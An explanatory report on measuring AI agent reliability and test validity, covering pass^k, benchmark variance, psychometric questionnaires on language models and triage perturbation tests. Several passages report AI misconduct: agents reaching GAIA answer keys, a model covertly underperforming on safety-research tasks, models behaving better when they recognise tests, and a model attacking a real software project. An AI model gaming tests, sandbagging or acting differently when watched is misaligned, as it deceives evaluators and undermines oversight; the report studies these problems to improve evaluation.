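The February version covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, according to a policy submission from Princeton. The final version added newer models, corrected the consistency formula and closed three routes to GAIA's answers. Before that, agents had access to a folder containing the answer key, could see the benchmark's name in file paths, and sometimes went straight to copies of the answers online. The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. There are no results for late-2026 models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2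 Astra or Gemini 4, so it is unknown whether they have narrowed the gap.

### Success across repeated runs

An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs has a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of succeeding in all of eight runs. Researchers call this measure pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k runs, which for this agent is almost 100% over eight runs. Pass@k is useful to a lawyer who can pick the best of eight drafts, but a pharmacy that acts on every answer needs to know pass^k.

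The 43% depends on the runs being independent with the same chance of success, which is often false because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solves 80% of its tasks and solves the remaining 20% half the time, its average is still 90%, but it will solve about 80% of tasks in all eight runs. Differences in difficulty always push the figure up, because the average of p⁸ across tasks can't be lower than the eighth power of the average p.

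The effect can be very large. In Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a vendor's test of 18 models on routine office tasks, GPT-5.5 came first by solving 52% of tasks in all five runs. It scored only about 60% under the most generous scoring. With a 60% chance of solving each task, it would have solved only about 8% (0.6⁵) in all five runs. The model was evidently dependable on about half the tasks and poor on most of the rest. A buyer who could identify in advance the tasks it handles dependably would have a good case for limiting the agent to them.

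The same multiplication applies to the steps within one long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 dependent steps without error about 61% of the time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found this geometric decline in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Multiplying the success rate of the early steps overestimates the agent's success on the whole task if early mistakes make later steps harder, and underestimates it if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes.

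Dependence between agents' errors is most harmful when one agent checks another. Suppose each of two agents misses 10% of dosing errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both, but if they always miss the same errors, 10% do. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. They advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components unless there is evidence that the components fail independently.

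### When a ranking reflects the test

The evaluation also adds variation. Pan and colleagues point out that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the runtime and the judge. An agent may rank first only because the sample contains many refunds, which it handles well, and would rank lower on a sample of cancellations. Statisticians call this an interaction between agent and task, and can separate it from a general advantage by estimating *variance components*, the amounts of variation that come from each source.

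The Princeton study illustrates several of these problems. With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. GPT-4o was the only judge of violations, and a stricter judge might have reported more. Faulty answers in the full set of 50 airline tasks also made agents that were confident and right look overconfident, so calibration was noticeably better on the 26 sound tasks.

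Task length can also reverse how models rank. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GLM-4.5 Air came first on short tasks, with a success rate of 94.9%, but fell to fourth on very long ones, with 66.7%. Llama 3.3 70B was about one percentage point behind Qwen3 30B on short tasks but 20 points ahead on very long ones. A law firm that wants an agent to review a whole contract file should therefore not choose one based on how well it answers questions about single clauses.

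Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated variance components for 22 agent benchmarks. They paid particular attention to the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. For a ranking of models, their measure of measurement reliability is

M / (M + T/n + S/s + E/(n × s))

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, S is the same for scaffolds, and E is what remains. The test uses n tasks and s scaffolds. With invented values of M = 1, T = 2, S = 1 and E = 3.3, a test with 50 tasks and two scaffolds has a measurement reliability of 0.64. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, while using six scaffolds with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.82.

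The real benchmarks gave similar results. On one test of web browsing, unlimited tasks would have raised the figure only from 0.148 to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks of the main dataset, rankings of models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, while rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, scored between 0.935 and 0.994. A hospital should therefore test the complete agent it intends to install and give less weight to rankings of models. The same caution applies to the Princeton results, because that team used only one scaffold for each benchmark.

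Hardy and colleagues found that, on every benchmark, the scores themselves were much less reliable than the rankings. This is a problem for deployment criteria that set a minimum score, because a test can reliably show that one agent is better than another without reliably showing that either scores above 95%.

### The objection that an agent can be consistently wrong

An agent that fails every task every time has perfect outcome consistency. On GAIA, the least accurate agent got only 12.9% of answers right but scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as the most accurate agent. The overall score has the same problem, since an agent with 25.7% accuracy and one with 76.2% both scored 0.82.

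Rabanser and colleagues reply to a related objection, that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that this holds for a perfect agent, but current agents are far from perfect, and two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its owner can find those tasks and keep the agent away from them. Consistent failures are also easier to detect in testing. A mistake that an agent makes every time shows up in the first run, while one that it makes in a tenth of runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs.

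This is a good argument for consistency as an aid to testing, but a consistent error does more harm if the tests miss it. An agent that always ignores kidney function will give the wrong dose to every patient whose dose depends on it, while an agent that ignores it only sometimes will get some of those doses right. A hospital should therefore set a minimum accuracy first and use consistency only to compare the agents that meet it. Pass^k is a better basis for a deployment criterion than outcome consistency, because an agent can't raise its score by failing repeatedly.

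Consistency is not always desirable, even in an accurate agent. A law firm that wants five different lines of argument would not want an agent that produces the same one five times. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and let users leave out metrics that conflict with their purpose. They also argue that more autonomous agents should meet a higher standard, since an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a human assistant. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into regular use, but they don't propose any numbers.

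## Whether a test score predicts behaviour: validity experiments on language models

Researchers check a test's validity by comparing its scores with a separate measure of behaviour, much as an employer might compare aptitude test scores with later job performance. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if the scores track the behaviour perfectly, 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if higher scores go with less of the behaviour.

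Most validity experiments on language models have used *self-reports*, questionnaires that ask respondents to rate statements such as "I think before I act". These are easy to run, and psychologists have decades of human results to compare them with. The Machine Mindprint relies on behavioural probes instead. The experiments mostly support that choice, though some found faults in behavioural tests too.

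### Questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2025) gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values, and ran each one five times. They then gave the models ordinary tasks in which the same attitudes might show. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters, and the researchers compared how often stereotyped words such as "warm" or "brilliant" appeared in letters for women and for men. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. For moral values, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas.

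Measurement reliability was mixed. When the researchers reworded the statements, most models changed their answers no more than a comparison group of 144 Americans did. Replacing the colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark also made little difference. Reversing the order of the answer options should not have mattered either, but on the sexism questionnaire Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers, while the larger Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91%.

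Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another about as psychologists would expect. Sexism and racism scores, for instance, correlated at 0.47. But with only 17 models, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about zero to 0.8, so the evidence is weak.

Scores on all three questionnaires had weakly positive or negative correlations with behaviour. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so the models with the best scores tended to show more bias in their letters and housing advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. A bank that chose a loan agent by its answers to a racism questionnaire might therefore pick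 one of the more biased candidates.

The study used only one task for each attitude, and counting words is a crude way to measure sexism. Other tasks might have given different correlations, but buyers still have no reason to trust the questionnaires without evidence from the task they need the model to do.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Test scores may predict behaviour poorly partly because the questions are too general. Many studies use the Big Five, which describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that such broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20. They compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which ask about attitudes and intentions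 in one particular situation. For example, a Big Five question might ask whether the respondent is generally cautious, while a planned-behaviour question might ask whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game.

The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings, such as the degree of randomness and the wording of its instructions, and checked whether its self-reports and its behaviour rose and fell together. The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation for half of the experiment and in separate conversations for the other half, as they would be if a hospital tested an agent one week and used it the next. The table gives the correlations for the matched questions, and its last column shows how consistent the behaviour was between the two arrangements.

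| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving way to others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias in sorting words | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the matched questions averaged 0.40 on the first three tasks, making them about as predictive as similar questions are for people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks, which is indistinguishable from zero.

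The result for giving way to others is the most worrying for a hospital or a bank. In a shared conversation, the model's questionnaire answers remain in its context, where they can act like an instruction. The correlation disappeared once the researchers removed them. The self-reports stayed fairly stable, at 0.59, but the behaviour did not. Implicit bias was very stable, but its correlation with the self-reports was negative. A model gave more stereotyped answers under the settings in which it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

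Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations when the researchers pooled the tasks. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Buyers usually want to know which of two models is more honest. These results do not show that they could use the questionnaire to find this out, because each correlation is within a single model, across its settings.

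### What models say and what they decide

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, directly measured how far self-reports differ from decisions. They wrote short scenarios that each target one narrow trait. The respondent chooses a number from 0 to 99 and explains the choice, and GPT-5.4 converts the response into a trait score from 1 to 5. The researchers tested the scenarios on up to 94 people and, after three rounds of revision, kept 11 in which people's decisions correlated with their own questionnaire answers. Those correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.54, so the two measures agree only loosely even in humans.

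For each model, the gap is the average over the Big Five traits of

(K − D)²

where K is the self-reported score and D the score from decisions. People had a gap of 0.445. The 14 models ranged from 0.189 to 2.170, and 11 of them had a larger gap than people did. The Chinese model GLM-5 rated itself 1.08 out of 5 on neuroticism, which covers anxiety and volatility, but its decisions scored 3.39. That one trait accounts for about 60% of its total gap.

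A small gap is not necessarily a good sign. Qwen3 1.7B, a tiny model, had the smallest gap, but its scores were mostly close to the midpoint on both measures, so they could hardly differ. The gap may also be unstable. DeepSeek V3.1's gap averaged 0.749 over three runs but was 1.856 in the single run used as the baseline for a later experiment.

Yang and colleagues also told the models to adopt personalities high or low on a trait. In 12 of the 14 models, the self-reports matched the assigned personality more closely than the decisions did. A hospital that writes "be cautious" into an agent's instructions should therefore check the agent's decisions, because the instruction may mainly change how the agent describes itself.

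Google researchers found a similar mismatch between models' self-reports and their advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned 155 questionnaire statements into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two opposing courses of action. They asked 25 models for advice on these dilemmas, and asked ten people per dilemma which course they preferred. They compared self-reports with advice only on dilemmas where people disagreed, because a model might abandon its usual tendency when one answer is plainly right. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive course more than half the time.

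Comparing a rating scale with a percentage is not very rigorous, because the percentage depends on which dilemmas the researchers wrote. A model's rank on self-report also often failed to match its rank on advice, which is more telling. The researchers made the models commit to one course of action, so the study can't show how often the models would have asked for more information. And an agent that gives a customer impulsive advice may not move money impulsively itself. In a summary of the work with the same title on Google's research blog, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) claim only that self-report has potential limitations.

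### Repeatable answers are not enough

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, show how repeatable a self-reported profile can be. They gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language, for a total of 14,130 questions. A classifier identified which model had produced a set of answers about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When trained on one language and tested on the other, it was right at most 78% of the time.

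Like fingerprints, these profiles may identify a model very well without predicting what it will do. According to the paper, further work must establish whether they predict behaviour in tasks other than self-report.

The missing answers are a separate problem for measurement invariance. After up to five attempts, 13.3% of the questions still had no usable answer. The share was 37.8% for DeepSeek V3.2 and about 3% for the Claude models. Kimi K2 gave no usable answer to 34.1% of the questions in English and 6.5% in Chinese, so its averages in the two languages are partly based on different questions.

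Another common measure of consistency, *Cronbach's alpha*, shows how well the items in one test go together. If respondents who score high on one item also score high on the rest, alpha is close to 1. For k items with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten test items with an average correlation of 0.61 between them give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which argues for using human personality tests on models, treats 0.70 as acceptable and 0.90 as excellent, but warns that a high alpha is not sufficient on its own.

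*Acquiescence bias*, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, can produce a high alpha by itself. Suppose ten statements all describe caution, such as "I check each dose twice", and three models rate their agreement from 1 to 5. One model answers 5 to every statement, another 4 and the third 2. The items correlate perfectly and alpha is 1, although no model has responded to the content. If five of the statements instead describe carelessness and are scored as 6 minus the answer, the model that always answers 5 gets five 5s and five 1s, an average of 3. The other two also average 3, so the apparent difference in caution disappears.

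Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that early chatbots often agreed with opposite statements about themselves. After reverse-scoring, items worded in opposite directions should have the same average score, as they roughly do for people. The averages differed by 0.6 points for GPT-4 and by 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models' answers also did not separate into the five traits found in people, so the test is not measurement invariant between people and models.

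Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, worked out how much of the variation between models comes from such a bias. They describe each answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level on the trait, and b is the bias. Here k is +1 for an item on which agreement indicates the trait and −1 for a reversed item. A strong trait raises answers to ordinary items and lowers answers to reversed ones, while a bias moves both in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between respondents' averages on the two kinds of item, the bias accounts for a share of (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents.

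For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among 56 models, which gives shares of 9% and 84%. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Across 29 tests, alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 when all or nearly all items were keyed in the same direction, and around zero or below when the items were balanced.

Acquiescence is only part of the explanation, because some models leaned towards disagreement. The bias also affected behavioural tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries, where a model may favour option B whether or not it is riskier. If a hospital's test always labelled escalation as option B, the hospital could not tell caution from a preference for the letter. Behavioural probes therefore need balanced labels and positions as much as questionnaires need reversed items.

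### Do human tests transfer to models?

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers can't interpret a model's scores on a human personality test as they would a person's. Meyer and colleagues agree that existing profiles are mostly artefacts, but leave open whether models lack stable tendencies or have some that different tests could measure.

*MindShift* (2025), by contrast, defends using the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, on models. It reports alphas of around 0.8, similar to those for people, and notes that the questionnaire's built-in check for inconsistent answers identified the models with untrustworthy results. That check is an advantage over simpler questionnaires. However, for the reasons above, a high alpha doesn't establish that the test is valid for models, and a model that describes itself consistently may still behave differently.

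Kocielnik and colleagues accept that broad traits do not predict what a model will do, but argue that a measure matched to a specific behaviour sometimes can. Their honesty result supports this, with a respectable correlation of 0.53 across separate conversations. However, that correlation leaves about 72% of the variation unexplained, and honesty was the only clear success among their four tasks.

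There is therefore strong evidence against using broad human inventories as deployment criteria, and promising but limited evidence for using matched measures. A pharmacy that wants to know whether an agent gives way to pressure should press it on real dosing questions, in fresh conversations, instead of asking whether it is easily persuaded. None of these studies covers late-2026 models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Meyer and colleagues found less bias in the ten proprietary models they tested than in open ones, so the newest models may answer more meaningfully, but that alone would not mean their answers predict their behaviour.

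### Framing and test awareness

Even a matched behavioural test can mislead if the agent behaves differently when the same work is described differently. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks under two descriptions. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the description called the work AI capabilities research, and about 10% when the description called it safety research. The model did not disclose its worse performance. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find the exact cause.

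For a profile, this is a failure of measurement invariance. A score from neutrally worded tasks would have overstated how well Astra did the work when the task description mentioned safety research. A law firm, for example, might want to give its agent the same legal question on behalf of a company accused of pollution and on behalf of the people suing it, to see whether the agent researches the case less thoroughly for the company. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show that legal agents do this.

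A model may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute examined a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario with other models, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. Their conduct may have improved, or they may have behaved better because they recognised the test, and we can't tell which from the lower attack rate alone. The replays also showed that Mythos 5's self-reports didn't match its behaviour. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, yet telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less.

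An example with invented numbers shows how much an agent's ability to recognise tests could matter. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of the cases it identifies as tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. In real work, both versions would break the rule about 10% of the time.

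Counting the runs in which a model mentions being tested gives only a rough estimate of how often it recognises a test. According to the news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than it mentions them. The outside evaluator Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this made its tests less informative. A good score is weaker evidence of how a model will behave unsupervised if the model recognised the test, although recognition does not prove that it changed its behaviour.

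### What a clinic or a bank would need

The most direct way to validate a profile is to record the probe scores first and then compare them with the agent's errors in supervised use. A clinic would run the probes on the agent it plans to install, with the same tools and instructions, and write down what each score predicts, such as a wrong dose in 2% of prescription renewals. The agent would then draft real renewals for some months while a pharmacist checked every one before it took effect. A bank could do the same with loan decisions, but because it may take years to learn whether a borrower repays, it would first have to compare the agent's decisions with those of experienced staff.

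The people who judge the errors should not know the probe scores, because their expectations may influence what they count as a mistake. They will also miss some errors, so a second pharmacist should assess a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's draft. The log should separate errors into the kinds that the profile scores. If the profile has a score for giving way to pressure, for example, the log must record whether a patient or doctor had pressed the agent before it made a mistake.

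A single clinic can check whether the predicted error rate is right. If the rate is 2%, 1,000 prescription renewals should produce about 20 errors, and the count would usually fall between 11 and 29. If the pharmacist finds 45, the rate predicted from the probes was much too low, and any threshold based on the probes is too lenient.

Testing whether the scores rank agents correctly takes far more data. Researchers would need about 47 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. No clinic will install that many, so hospitals or banks would have to pool their results, using the same probes and the same definitions of error.

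A clinic or bank should also check whether the profile predicts errors better than a plain accuracy score does. If two agents are equally accurate, the one that resists pressure better in the probes should make fewer mistakes when patients or customers insist. If it does not, the clinic or bank should drop the pressure score from its deployment criteria, even if the score is highly repeatable.

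## Perturbation testing in medicine: how small changes to a case alter the advice

Perturbation tests in the strict sense change only details that should not affect the advice. A test of medical advice must also change details that do matter and check that the advice changes in the right direction. A program that told every caller to see a doctor tomorrow would pass a strict perturbation test, but it would delay emergency care for a caller having a stroke.

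Whether a change is relevant depends on the case. A patient's sex is irrelevant to a sore throat but matters for lower abdominal pain, where pregnancy is a possible cause. "My friend says it's nothing" gives a doctor very little information, while "my friend says I'm slurring my words" may point to a stroke. Clinicians therefore have to label each change as relevant or irrelevant to the particular case before the test begins.

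### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage advice, which covers how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

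Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs, which made 60 cases. The researchers then varied four details, each with two settings:

- the patient's race (Black or white)
- the patient's sex
- a comment from someone else that was falsely reassuring or falsely alarming, or no comment
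- an obstacle to care, such as a lack of transport, or no obstacle

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 variants of each case, or 960 in total. The researchers entered each variant once, in a new conversation, and the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had independently set the correct level. They accepted two neighbouring levels for half of the cases, and the table covers the other half, which have a single correct level. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more.

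| Correct advice | Cases | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The chatbot did worst at the two extremes. Its stated confidence was little help in spotting its errors, averaging 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones.

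The 52% figure for missed emergencies rests on only four cases, which cover severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In another test, of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), the chatbot gave the right advice all 128 times. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the errors came in cases with an "element of time". For example, the patient with asthma can still speak in full sentences but is getting worse.

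### One patient in sixteen variants

One of the four emergency cases is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is thirsty, urinates often and feels slightly sick. Blood tests confirm ketoacidosis, so the correct advice is to go to the emergency department. The supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper lists the five variants in which the chatbot instead advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

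| Patient | No added detail | Comment from someone else | Obstacle to care | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency |
| White woman | Emergency | Emergency | 24–48 hours | Emergency |
| Black man | 24–48 hours | 24–48 hours | Emergency | Emergency |
| Black woman | 24–48 hours | Emergency | 24–48 hours | Emergency |

None of these details should affect the advice. The chatbot under-triaged four of the eight Black patients and one of the eight white patients, but with so few answers, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 28% of the time. Across all the urgent and emergency cases with a single correct level, it under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them, so the study neither shows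 racial bias nor rules it out.

Because the researchers entered each variant only once, they can't separate the effect of a detail from random variation. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, an earlier study of GPT-4, ran every combination of prompt and patient ten times. The variation in answers to identical prompts could then be compared with the variation between different wordings. A clinic needs the same comparison before it concludes that a detail changed the answer.

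The blood tests, unlike the other details, are relevant. Without them, the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 variants. Adding results that confirmed the emergency made its advice less urgent in five of them. In its explanations, the chatbot identified the ketoacidosis but cited other details, such as normal potassium, as reassuring.

Irrelevant test results can also change the chatbot's response. For a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants without blood tests and in none of the 16 with normal blood tests, although normal results do not make such a patient any safer. The pattern reversed in another suicide scenario, where the banner appeared in 7 of 16 variants without test results and in all 16 with them, so a clinic could not have predicted when it would appear.

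### When a friend or relative plays down the symptoms

Of the four details, only the comment from someone else had a statistically clear effect, and only in cases with two acceptable levels. The chatbot's advice shifted in 13.3% of variants with a comment and 3.3% of those without, a fourfold difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 11.7, but this comes from a model that compares variants of the same case and is not the ratio of the two rates.

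The paper's abstract attributes the effect to friends and family who minimised the symptoms, but some of the comments were false alarms. Only 21 of the 40 shifts with and without comments were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. In urgent and emergency cases with one correct level, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment (13.4%) than without (17.9%), but the difference could easily be chance. The study is therefore good evidence that other people's opinions sway the chatbot in borderline cases, but it does not show that a reassuring friend makes it miss emergencies.

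### Tone, typing errors and missing images

Patients also differ in how they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered health questions from Reddit and cancer patients' messages in nine ways, including swapping the patient's gender, adding typing errors or extra spaces, and making the language more dramatic. They left out conditions specific to one sex so that gender would be irrelevant. They asked GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic or needed resources such as a test.

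Dramatic language had the largest effect. With it, the answer about managing at home changed more often than at baseline, by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for typing errors and 6.4 for extra spaces. The direction of the changes matters more to patients than how often they occur. On the same question, advice to seek less care became 6.5 points more common with dramatic language and 3.6 points more common with extra spaces, while the increase for typing errors was indistinguishable from zero. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

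The results for typing errors and spaces are the most trustworthy, because simple text rules made those changes and can't have altered the medical content. Gourabathina and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write the dramatic and hesitant versions. Hesitant wording can carry information, since "I think the pain has moved" is weaker evidence than "the pain has moved". All four models are also now old.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) tested how models respond when they lose information they need. The researchers gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 multiple-choice questions with medical images. For 175 of these questions, clinicians agreed that the image was needed to work out the answer. When the researchers removed it, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 37.7%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5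 Pro and o3 scored about the same as GPT-5 without the image. These models may have used clues in the answer options or remembered published questions. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which the benchmark counts as failure even though a clinic would want the model to refuse.

In another test, the team took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so it often failed to follow the new evidence, though some of the new images may have been harder to read.

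Gu and colleagues combine their tests into a robustness score, but one component is flawed because it counts any loss of accuracy after an image is removed as fragility. A model that never used the images would lose no accuracy and get full marks for that component. A score should reward stability only when the change is irrelevant to the answer.

### Criticism of the triage test

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design of the ChatGPT Health test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company added in Medical Economics that it built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test's prompt required the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information.

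The journal's peer review file contains objections similar to those from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the findings. One reviewer doubted that tidy cases written by clinicians resemble what patients type. Another argued that a forced choice might hide hedged advice, and that 16 variants which rarely change the answer do not amount to 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effect of each detail, and that messier real messages would probably produce worse results. They added the textbook emergencies and acknowledged the forced choice as a limitation, but did not try other prompts.

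*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the baseline variant of the 60 cases (a white man, no comment, no obstacle): GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the under-triage rate for the four emergency cases, by case wording and answer format.

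| Wording of the case | Choice of one level | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The rate in the highest cell was three times that in the lowest, although the medical facts were the same. In the patient-style free-text answers, every miss was advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, in practice often the same day, and many answers added that the patient should go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high. Two language models acting as judges then assigned this conditional advice to one of the four levels. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. An earlier version of their paper argued that natural wording improves triage, but they no longer defend that as a general claim. The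 doctor who checked a sample of answers for them also disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department, so most of the 33 original misses are in dispute.

The objection about follow-up questions holds only if chatbots ask them before giving advice. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) revealed cases in up to three stages and assessed the advice at each one. For instance, a chatbot should first question a patient who reports only dizziness, but direct them to emergency care if they then mention weakness on one side. Even when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the 11 models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases that called for it.

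### From changed answers to a deployment criterion

A clinic could base a deployment criterion on the *flip rate*, the share of irrelevant changes after which the advice becomes less urgent than it was for the baseline variant. The flip rate counts every such change, whereas improvements elsewhere can offset them in the Princeton team's ratio of average accuracies. The published ChatGPT Health results are detailed enough to calculate the flip rate for the four emergency cases.

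| Emergency case | Advice for the baseline variant | Flips among the other 15 | Under-triage among all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | Emergency | 0 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | Emergency | 5 | 5 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | Emergency | 15 | 15 |
| Asthma, with test results | 24–48 hours | 0 | 13 |

The asthma cases show why the flip rate alone isn't enough. With test results, the chatbot's advice was wrong for the baseline variant and never became less urgent in the others, so the flip rate is zero despite 13 misses. With symptoms only, the baseline happened to be the only one of 16 variants with the right answer, so the flip rate is 100%. With any other variant as the baseline, the rate would have been zero. A clinic should therefore run the baseline several times and compare every answer with the doctors' answers.

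Some flips are more dangerous than others, so the clinic should weight them by harm. For cases of urgency u, the weighted rate is

H(u) = Σ w(u, v) × f(u, v)

where f(u, v) is the share of irrelevant changes that move the advice from u down to a less urgent level v, and w(u, v) is the harm of that move. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant changes to emergency cases move the advice to "24–48 hours" six times and to "monitor at home" once. The plain flip rate is 0.7%. If the clinic gives the first kind of flip a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 10, the weighted rate is (6 × 1 + 1 × 10)/1,000, or 1.6%.

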